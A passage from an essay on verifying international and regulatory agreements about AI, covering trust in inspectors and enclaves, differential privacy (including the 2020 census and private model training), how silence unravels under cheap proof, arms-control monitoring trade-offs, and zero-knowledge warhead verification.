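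The records matter more as evidence that AI could quickly change how safe other problems seem. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that Claude recovered the key from a weakened version of HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not threaten any system in use. HAWK and most homomorphic encryption rely on mathematical structures called lattices. By December 2026 a panel of cryptographers called CIRG had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, so it would be premature to treat lattices as a safe replacement for RSA.

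A cryptographic scheme can also fail without anyone solving the mathematical problem it relies on. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes a way to forge certain 1,024-bit RSA signatures that is somewhat faster than factoring the key. The attack took 1,380 years of processor time and works only on signatures without the usual padding, so it has little practical effect. But a verifier who tracked only factoring records would have missed it.

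Designers can choose whether a future breakthrough would expose the prover's file or let the prover swap it for another. A commitment can hide its contents perfectly, so that every possible file is consistent with the published string, or bind the prover perfectly, so that only one file is. It can't do both, because if every file is consistent with the string, a powerful enough computer could find a second file to substitute for the first.

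If a commitment scheme is perfectly hiding, a codebreaking breakthrough would let provers cheat from then on, but old commitments would still reveal nothing, and proofs that verifiers had already checked would remain convincing. Provers still couldn't cheat under a perfectly binding scheme, but someone who had stored the old commitments might be able to work out their contents. A state whose secrets must last for decades should therefore insist on perfect hiding. Encrypted weights are more exposed, because a thief can copy them now and wait for a better way to decrypt them.

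### When moving trust is an improvement

Splitting trust among rivals usually helps. Anyone trying to cheat at the neutral data centre, or in a proof system's setup, would need help from a rival with a strong reason to refuse. Few inspectors offer this protection, because each works for somebody. But the parties sharing trust must be independent. A second attestation service adds very little if both services send their evidence to Nvidia.

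It also helps if outsiders can inspect what they have to trust. Anyone can check a published proof system for a missing equation, but only the manufacturer knows the full design of an advanced chip. An inspector's loyalties are also hard to examine, though courts and colleagues have long experience of doing so.

The hardest condition to meet is that people notice when trust fails. Someone who repeats a test can discover a false certificate, but the theft of a model can go unnoticed because the original stays in place, whether the copy leaked through an inspector or a broken enclave. Cheating by the prover is easier to deter. The 2026 working draft uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the gain. If a state would lose 50 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain,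 even a 5% chance of detection should be enough to deter it.

That calculation depends on others treating a failed check as evidence of cheating. A random hardware error can cause the same mismatch as fraud, and a state that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. The draft therefore recommends measuring the false-alarm rate before the system goes into use, and agreeing in advance on how the parties will investigate a failed check and reach a verdict.

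By these standards, an open proof system that both sides check with their own software is better than an inspector for the claims it can prove. An enclave in an independent company's cloud is probably better than a developer's promise not to keep an auditor's questions, because the cloud company has little reason to break in. But the same enclave is probably worse than an inspector if a hostile state has sole custody of it, because the state could defeat it with cheap equipment and forge a report that would look genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. Rival states that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors.

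## What differential privacy shows about accuracy and confidentiality

Suppose an overseer and a developer both trust a perfect enclave, or an inspector nobody could bribe, to read the developer's records and publish only the totals that both sides agreed on. Those totals can still expose the records behind them, much as the average salary helped firm A work out what C paid. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that differential privacy, which she helped invent, deals with this problem.

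For example, a regulator might ask how many conversations with a chatbot produced a harmful output last month and be told 40. If it then asks for the number outside one small town and is told 39, anyone who sees both answers and knows who the chatbot's only user in that town is can work out that one of her conversations produced a harmful output, even though both answers were totals.

Anyone who uses differential privacy has to choose ε, which puts a number on the trade-off between accuracy and confidentiality. That makes the method a good test of whether the trade-off can disappear.

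### A noisy count

Let *M* be a procedure that publishes a result, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two databases that differ in one record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Perfect privacy requires ε to be zero, but then no record has any effect, so the result contains no information about the data and is useless.

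The *Laplace mechanism* is the simplest way to satisfy the definition. It adds a random number *x* to the true answer, where the probability density of *x* is proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*b*). Small errors are the most likely, and errors in either direction are equally likely. One conversation can change a count by at most 1, so it shifts the density curve by at most 1 and changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). Setting *b* = 1/ε makes this factor e^ε, the most that the definition allows. If one record could change the answer by up to Δ, *b* would have to be Δ/ε.

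The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × *b*. For the count of 40, the choices look like this:

| ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of the published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14 | 10 to 70 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 37 to 43 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.14 | 40, after rounding |

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so its cost falls mostly on statistics about small groups.

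The noise also depends on what counts as a record. If one person might have had as many as ten harmful conversations, hiding all of them requires Δ = 10, and the noise at ε = 1 is as large as it was for a single conversation at ε = 0.1.

### Repeated questions

If the regulator could ask for the same count 100 times, each time with fresh noise at ε = 1, the average of the answers would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and rounding it would almost always give exactly 40. The definition accounts for this because each answer can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so *k* answers can multiply it by up to e^(*k*ε). The 100 answers together therefore have an ε of 100.

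Privacy loss adds up in the same way across different questions about the same records. A data holder who wants a total ε of 1 over 100 questions can give each only 0.01, and the noise in each answer then has a standard deviation of 141, more than three times the count. If the data holder accepts a tiny probability, written δ, that the limit fails, more careful accounting lets the noise grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

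Abowd and Schmutte (2018) point out in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* that a data holder can compute the total privacy loss from everything it has published, which is one of the method's main strengths. They add that no later analysis of the results can weaken the guarantee, even if it uses outside information. The data holder can also publish the algorithm and the value of ε, keeping only the random numbers secret. However, ε limits the worst-case loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller, depending on the data and on what attackers already know.

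### The reconstruction theorem

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that no method can give accurate answers to every question and still protect everyone.

Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, 1 if the person received a harmful output and 0 if not. An attacker can ask how many 1s there are in any group of people, and every answer is within *E* of the true count. She looks for any list of *n* bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. The true list fits, so she will find at least one.

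Her list must be close to the true one. Suppose it marks 0 for *k* people whose true bit is 1. The true count for this group is *k*, and the count on her list is 0. Both are within *E* of the published answer for the group, so *k* is at most 2*E*. The same reasoning applies to the people she wrongly marks 1, so she makes at most 4*E* mistakes. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10 in the published answers, she gets at least 960 people right.

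That attack needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many to ask for. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version that needs not much more than *n* questions and works when the errors are well below √*n*. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so errors of a few dozen would not protect them.

The proof doesn't depend on how the data holder produces the answers, so it applies to rounding and to any kind of noise, and a faster computer or a better algorithm won't change the result. The data holder can give fewer answers, give less accurate ones, or expose the records. An error of √*n* is 10% in a town of 100 people but only 0.1% in a population of a million, so the theorem still allows many useful statistics about large populations.

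### Choosing ε

Abowd and Schmutte treat the choice between accuracy and privacy as an economic problem. They plot the best accuracy that an agency can achieve at each level of privacy loss, measured by ε, with its data and the methods it knows. The resulting curve is a version of the oversight-secrecy frontier, with the public in place of the verifier.

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. For a single count, the average squared error is 2/ε², so raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts it from 200 to 50, while raising ε from 1 to 1.1 cuts it only from 2 to about 1.7. Abowd and Schmutte recommend raising ε only as long as the public values the added accuracy more than the privacy it loses. The curve can be derived mathematically, but finding the stopping point requires knowing how much people value accuracy and privacy. The choice also has to be collective, because everyone uses the same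 statistics, the same ε applies to everyone, and people can't opt out of a census.

Accuracy and confidentiality both matter. Abowd and Schmutte apply their method to federal money for school districts, which goes to the wrong places if the figures are wrong. They also recall that in the Second World War the US Census Bureau gave the army small-area data, and summary tables were enough for the army to use in interning Japanese Americans.

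### The 2020 census

John Abowd, who was also the Census Bureau's chief scientist, led its adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census. Officials said that faster computers, voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report that Connecticut Public republished.

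The Bureau had tested this danger on its own tables from 2010. Abowd and colleagues later reported that 34 of the published tables were enough to rebuild every record correctly in 70% of census blocks, the smallest areas in the census. Those blocks were home to 97 million people. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the Bureau's first experiment had no control group, and that random guesses would have produced most of its matches. This criticism of the early figures is fair. The Bureau's best answer is that it could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, for whom guessing works badly.

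The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, but it did add noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw districts. Its early test versions used an ε of 4 for data about people. After data users complained, it raised this to 10.3, and then to 17.14 for the final release, with another 2.47 for housing. Taken literally, an ε of 17.14 allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 28 million. That is a very weak guarantee, although it covers all the tables together, and an attacker would have to combine a great many of them to approach the limit. The repeated increases show that the Bureau was choosing a point on the trade-off curve between accuracy and privacy under political pressure, much as Abowd and Schmutte describe.

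Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard tested the version with ε = 10.3. They found that it undercounted racially and politically mixed neighbourhoods, and that states could no longer equalise district populations as precisely as courts expected. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues were less worried. They found that mapmakers could still balance districts tolerably and detect racially polarised voting. The Bureau raised ε again and advised people to combine blocks before relying on the figures.

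Some of the bias arose because the Bureau adjusted the noisy figures to be non-negative whole numbers that added up to the state totals. Suppose 1,000 blocks are empty and each gets Laplace noise with ε = 1. Changing the negative results to zero leaves an average of half a person per block, or 500 people who don't exist. To keep the state total correct, the algorithm has to subtract 500 people from the counts of populated blocks. This adjustment doesn't weaken privacy, but it makes populated blocks look smaller than they are and empty ones look inhabited.

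Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy. Three federal judges refused to block it, and the state later dropped the case. States across the country drew their maps with the noisy data. A newer challenge from Florida has also failed so far. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, judges dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it came too late and a new version in July for lack of standing, and the plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court.

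### Swapping, suppression and the ban on noise

Some methods handle the trade-off better than others. In earlier censuses the Bureau used *swapping*, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the share of swapped households secret, so users could not allow for the errors that swapping introduced.

In 2024 Kenny and colleagues found the final 2020 system about as accurate as swapping. Its errors were generally no larger than a census's other errors, though they could be substantial in very small places. This result is more persuasive because they had criticised the earlier version. Abowd and colleagues found that swapping failed to stop reconstruction when they tuned it to similar accuracy, though Abowd had a stake in that conclusion. If both findings hold, differential privacy gives more confidentiality at about the same accuracy, and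 lets outsiders inspect the method, which they previously had to take on trust. That would be an outward move by the test used for the oversight-secrecy frontier.

Whether adding noise is better than *suppression*, or withholding figures, depends more on what people need. If a county has 100 residents in some category and its three towns have 60, 37 and 3, withholding only the 3 doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract the other two figures from the total. The agency has to withhold a second town's figure as well. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) warns that such additional suppressions can cause cascading gaps in other tables. Adding noise would let the agency publish a figure for all three towns, although the 3 might appear as 1 or 5.

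*Coarsening*, or publishing rounded or grouped figures, looks more honest because users can see what the agency has done. But if someone knows that a count is either 44 or 45, and the agency rounds it to the nearest ten, they can work out the exact count from the published figure. Coarsening protects people well only if it removes a lot of detail.

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* banned adding noise to any new statistics by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It made coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, and acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy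 Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, think the order brings the Census Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which its own simulated attacks had shown to be too weak.

The department's case rests on trust as well as accuracy. A spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. People may reasonably dislike an official figure that its publisher has deliberately altered. But the privacy researcher Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that removing useful tools leaves the underlying trade-offs in place. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), expects the order to bring less privacy, less usable data, or both.

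Even the officials carrying out the order agree there is a trade-off. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) describes a session in August at which they said repeatedly that accuracy, detail and confidentiality affect one another. These three correspond closely to the options Dinur and Nissim left. Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau told the audience that finding the right balance "is inherently a policy decision". Hart agreed, and complained that the Bureau had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter.

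Accounts of the likely losses differ. Hart, who attended the session, reports that no products will end because of the order. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on attendees' notes, reports that whole data sets will be lost. In both accounts, small populations are the hardest to protect. Two days later, the Census Bureau (2026) said it had not yet set a release date for the latest one-year results of the American Community Survey, its main yearly household survey, because it was still assessing the order.

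For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and make its decisions in 2028. Abowd told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the redistricting data, and that most mapmakers would probably find them unusable. A later administration could revoke the order before those data are published. Hardy (2026) says in *Counted* that the White House budget office is considering a citizenship question for 2030, which would make the answers more sensitive just as the Bureau loses its strongest protection.

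### The cost of training a model privately

AI developers can use differential privacy to stop a model from memorising its training data. Each training example changes the model's weights. The developer limits the size of each example's change and adds noise to the combined change, so that no single example has much effect on the finished model.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues' *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google's model has a billion parameters and was trained with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, because noise matters less in a large sum. When the team prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, it found no case of the model reproducing the rest, whereas every Gemma model trained without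 differential privacy had reproduced some.

Differential privacy made VaultGemma less accurate. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, scored 40%. On a test of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52% and Gemma 3 1B scored 71%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe.

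The guarantee is also weaker for repeated documents. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a document that appears seven times, the limit is therefore closer to an ε of 14, which allows a factor of 1.2 million instead of 7.4.

More recent work suggests that standard measures understate how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on some of the same subjects. For articles about AI, an automatic checker judged 37.7% of the model's claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored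 32.9%, so the extra training at ε = 8 seems not to have improved accuracy on these subjects.

Models trained with differential privacy filled gaps in their knowledge of rare facts with false claims, rather than leaving those facts out. They often scored better than ordinary models on the usual measure of text prediction, but still got more facts wrong. The extra private training did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned without protection. The automatic checker was imperfect, but human readers also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

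### When the total is the secret

Differential privacy suits AI oversight when the secrets belong to users, as with a monthly count of harmful conversations. Counts that cover different conversations don't use up the same privacy budget, although someone who uses the chatbot every month still loses a little privacy with each count. Facebook added differentially private noise to data it gave researchers.

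Differential privacy does not hide a developer's own secrets, which are usually facts about many records at once. If a company generated 30% of its training data with a secret method, a noisy figure will still come out near 30%, because hiding any single document's small effect takes little noise. A more accurate figure reveals more about the method.

The company could ask for enough noise to hide whether its chatbot produced 40 harmful outputs or 400. It would then have to treat the difference of 360 as if it came from one record, and at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 509. The regulator would learn almost nothing about the count it asked for.

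A developer also has different incentives from a statistical agency, which makes its own figures worse if it chooses a small ε. The developer might be glad to choose one, and could say that it was protecting its users. Suppose a rule allows 35 harmful outputs a month and the true number is 40. With ε = 1, the published figure would be 35 or lower about once in 300 months. With ε = 0.1, that would happen in 30% of months. The regulator should therefore choose ε, or at least have to agree to it.

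The developer also should not generate the noise alone, because it could keep drawing random numbers until it got one it liked. The developer and the regulator could generate them together, or the developer could prove that it had used random numbers it committed to beforehand, provided that it had no control over them. Trask and colleagues describe the general problem when they write that privacy "exists in tension with verification". A developer can blame a bad figure on the noise that protects users, and a regulator that wants to rule out that explanation has to ask for a larger ε or for data on more conversations.

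## What a verified statement gives away

A developer or a state could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the true figure is within the rules, instead of publishing a noisy total. The proof reveals only that this statement is true, but even that may be useful to a rival.

### A training run below the cap

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations, and a state proves its largest run stayed below the cap. Its rival had thought the run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, with each factor of ten equally likely. The proof rules out the range from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, which the rival had given a one-in-four chance.

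One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A statement to which the rival assigned probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits, so this proof carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. If the rival had already been 95% sure the state was complying, the proof would have carried only 0.07 bits. A state therefore reveals very little by proving that it respects a cap everyone expects it to respect.

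Each well-chosen question can halve the range, so *k* answers place the figure in one of 2^*k* intervals. In this example, two answers would narrow the figure to a single factor of ten, and five would narrow it to a factor of about 1.3. If a treaty body, an export office and a domestic regulator each used a different threshold, the rival could combine their published results to narrow the range.

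The timing of a proof is also informative. If a state has to issue one after every large training run, the dates show how often it trains, and a long gap may suggest that a project is in trouble. The state would avoid revealing this if it instead issued one proof each month covering all its large runs, even if there were none.

The choice of statement also reveals information. Negotiators who hold out for a cap of 10²⁷ when the other side offers 10²⁶ suggest that they are planning something in between. Verifiers, too, reveal their concerns to the prover if they suddenly ask to test what a model knows about tracking submarines.

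A state can also refuse to prove anything. Baker and colleagues note that others could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That inference is weaker the more often compliant states refuse. Suppose one state in ten is breaking the rules, and those states always refuse. If half of the compliant states also refuse, because an inspection would expose other secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only from 10% to 18%. If safe proofs leave only 5% of compliant states with a reason to refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 69%.

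### Why silence unravels

Economists have studied what happens when proof is free. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since he would have said seven if it held seven. If he leaves a box unlabelled, they conclude that it is empty.

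Suppose that the quality of some product is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If all sellers kept quiet, every product would sell for 50, so sellers with products above 50 gain by proving their quality. Buyers then know that the remaining products average 25, so sellers with products above 25 also disclose, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. After seven rounds, only sellers with products below 1 still keep quiet. Sensible buyers assume the worst about quiet sellers from the start, which Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls "extreme skepticism".

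The result doesn't depend on the even spread. Any seller can prove his exact quality and get the full price for it, so he will be vague only if vagueness pays at least as well. But buyers pay each seller in a vague group the group's average value, which is less than the best seller would get by proving his quality, unless all the values are equal.

Proofs that are easy to produce can therefore make secrecy harder to maintain. At present, a laboratory that won't publish evidence for its safety scores can say that the evidence would expose its weights, and this is equally plausible whether the scores are good or bad. If laboratories could easily prove their scores without exposing their weights, those with good scores would do so, and a technology designed to protect secrets would reveal the poor scores of those that didn't use it. A regulator would welcome this, but a government would not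 want its enemies to learn in the same way that its army was poorly equipped.

Unravelling can stop early or fail to start, for several reasons:

- **Proof may be costly.** If disclosure costs *c*, the seller who is just indifferent has a quality *t* for which *t* − *c* = *t*/2, so everyone below 2*c* stays silent. Suppose an ordinary inspection leaks trade secrets worth 30. Sellers below 60 will then refuse it. If a zero-knowledge proof cuts the cost to 5, only those below 10 will.
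- **Some honest sellers may have no proof to offer.** If 10% of sellers can't prove anything, whatever their quality, and buyers can't tell who they are, then sellers below 24 can hide among them. If half can't, sellers below 41 can hide. Proofs of training work only for small models so far, so a laboratory that offers none for its largest model reveals nothing by its silence.
- **The audience may not notice that anything is missing.** Milgrom's result requires a decision-maker who can detect withholding. A verifier who has never heard of a model won't wonder why there is no proof about it.
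- **The claim may be too vague to prove.** In Grossman's example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. "This model is safe" is closer to the doctor's second claim.
- **People may not draw the conclusion.** Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat it as a central puzzle that real sellers often don't disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran experiments on this and found that people don't infer enough from silence. An intelligence agency is probably more suspicious than a shopper, though it can also be too suspicious.

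The argument also assumes that everyone gains by looking good, which isn't always true when the secret is military. A state that proves it has a powerful new weapon also helps its enemies prepare for it.

### Monitoring that helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, when an agreement could save both money. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because inspectors with enough access would catch a cheat. But the same access may show the inspecting state how to attack.

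Their model has one state, B, that might arm in secret, and another, A, that monitors it. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, B will comply with a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides, which A can offer B as a reward for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

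For example, let *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1. If λ is 0.1, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If B can build the weapon twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, monitoring has to catch seven-eighths of them.

More openness from B may also help A in a war or an arms race. Past some point, A would gain more by exploiting what it has seen than by keeping the deal, so B won't open itself that far. If that point came at τ = 0.5, the two states could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

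Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could accept more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. A technology that revealed only compliance could therefore bring very large gains.

Their evidence comes from three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials nevertheless took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. They reasoned like Grossman's buyers, but inspection carried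 serious risks for Iraq even if it had no weapons.

A common alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the political scientist Gregory Koblentz found no evidence for this and plenty against it. They also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but this is harder to establish because the US government already wanted Saddam gone.

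Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain didn't want them to see how low its military stocks had fallen. France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, and that guarantee would have looked worthless if inspectors had revealed what the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

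In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. Later in the decade, negotiators settled on narrower inspections. The American plan gave access to only one missile factory, where a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials accepted the risk that some violations might go undetected, and the two sides signed the treaty.

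These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off arose in all three, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending it caused. The missile talks fit the theory well, though the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds. The archives do show that officials in several countries worried about the trade-off in much the same terms.

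Cryptographic proofs would have helped with some of these worries more than others. The American sensor did for missiles roughly what a zero-knowledge proof does for data, but no proof about data could have replaced a physical inspection of Saddam's palaces. Britain could in principle have proved that its stocks were below an agreed limit without showing how far below. But France could then have asked for proof that the stocks were above some minimum, and a British refusal would have revealed that Britain had little or nothing in stock.

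### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In an extreme form of the problem, nuclear inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead. Engineers have designed *information barriers*, devices that measure a warhead but display only a pass or a fail. But according to *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the warhead's owner could tamper with the electronics, and the inspector could use them to snoop.

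That paper, by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes never recording the sensitive measurement. An earlier version from 2012, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If both buckets hold 829, he knows that the bags matched, but not whether each held 17 or 70.

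For warheads, the inspector shines a beam of neutrons through each object onto a row of detectors. The pattern that gets through would reveal the design, so the owner loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern. Suppose 1,200 neutrons would register at some position with nothing in the way, and 700 register behind a real warhead. The owner preloads 500. A matching warhead adds 700, and the inspector reads 1,200, give or take about 35 from random variation. She reads about the same number at every position, whatever the design. She could have produced this list of numbers herself, so she learns nothing about the warhead from it.

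A cheating owner could present a fake with a preload made to match it. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead she already believes to be real. With ten objects and a 10% chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the fake would pass 19% of the time. Two independent rounds would reduce that to under 4%.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They arranged the cubes under an aluminium cover and compared the patterns using seven detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the variation in the counts around the expected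 total of 1,191 was consistent with chance. The cover and the preload concealed the pattern's shape and materials.

The team also tried four fakes. The test clearly detected a pattern with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The result was less clear for a pattern with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, since chance alone would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle rather than a usable inspection.

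By design, the inspector still learns how many objects the owner declares and whether they match the reference, but not whether the reference is a warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, points out that every object could match and still be an empty container. The inspector could pick the reference from a missile on active duty, but she would then have to make sure nobody swapped it between inspections.

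The method also protects the design only if the test goes well. If an object doesn't match, the difference shows up in the counts and reveals part of the preload. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but Marleau and colleagues note that honest errors can leak secrets too. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload, and a slight misalignment repeated over many inspections could reveal the edges of the parts.

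A later design hides the warhead behind a filter of unknown thickness. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the inspector can work out the combined mass of warhead and filter, which sets an upper limit on the warhead's mass. Adding one or two kilograms of plutonium to the filter makes that limit too loose to be useful. So the owner can choose how much the inspector learns, but the inspector still learns something.

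### Agreeing on what to reveal

Defenders of verification can reply that the parties decide what to prove and can choose coarse statements, like the one from the missile sensor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example for AI, in which a chip's response times to servers around the world prove roughly where it is. The owner might reveal the region but not the building.

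Coarse statements also make cheating easier. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a check that would confirm only that an object contained at least a minimum mass of plutonium of roughly the right type. Glaser and colleagues observe that an owner who knows such thresholds knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. The owner could remove some plutonium and still pass if the rest met the minimum mass. The comparison with a reference warhead is stricter, and in their simulations it detected the removal of 800 grams.

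The parties can also negotiate a complete list of questions in advance. If the list contains four yes-or-no questions, the answers reveal at most four bits on average, and much less if everyone expects compliance. Answering on a fixed schedule removes most of what the timing would reveal. Negotiation can't easily prevent unravelling, though, because if a state volunteers to prove something flattering that isn't on the list, others will wonder why its rivals don't do the same.

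States can also negotiate who will be able to verify a statement. A state that wants to reassure one rival without informing others may prefer an interactive proof, which convinces only the inspector who took part. But Marleau and colleagues expect both sides of an arms agreement to also want third parties convinced, which means sharing the information more widely.

When each side proves the same things about itself, the disclosure can still hurt one side more, even though the deal looks fair. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States usually favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them, because Soviet spies could already learn a lot from America's open society. American officials between the world wars also rejected mutual inspections, partly because Japan might have learned too much about the defences of the Philippines.

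### Which secrets a proof can protect

A proof can protect a secret only if the statement it verifies would still be true if the secret were different. A vast number of possible models could come from a training run that stays below a cap of 10²⁷ operations, so proving that a run did so reveals almost nothing about the model's weights.

| Secret | A statement that leaves it hidden | A question that exposes it |
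|---|---|---|
| Weights, code or a weapon's design | The run stayed below the cap, or the warhead matches the reference | A long series of detailed questions that only one design would fit |
| Being behind | The largest run stayed below 10²⁷ operations | Was it above 10²⁵? |
| Being ahead | The model refused nearly all dangerous requests | How well does it do the hardest research tasks? |
| Having broken the rule | None | Did every run stay below the cap? |

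Weights and designs are the easiest secrets to protect, because an overseer seldom needs to know them for their own sake. A state can also hide that it is behind, as long as the rules set only upper limits. If its largest run used 10²⁴ operations, it can prove compliance as easily as a state that stopped just short of the cap. It loses this protection if its rivals start proving how large their runs were, because people will then assume that its own were small.

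A laboratory's lead is harder to hide, since a regulator has good reason to ask what the most capable models can do. Facts that look harmless separately can also reveal more when combined. Suppose a laboratory proves that it trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, and anyone can see that the model performs as well as rivals that needed 10²⁶. Competitors then know that the laboratory has a method about ten times as efficient. The proof doesn't explain the method, but competitors now have reason to look for it or try to steal it.

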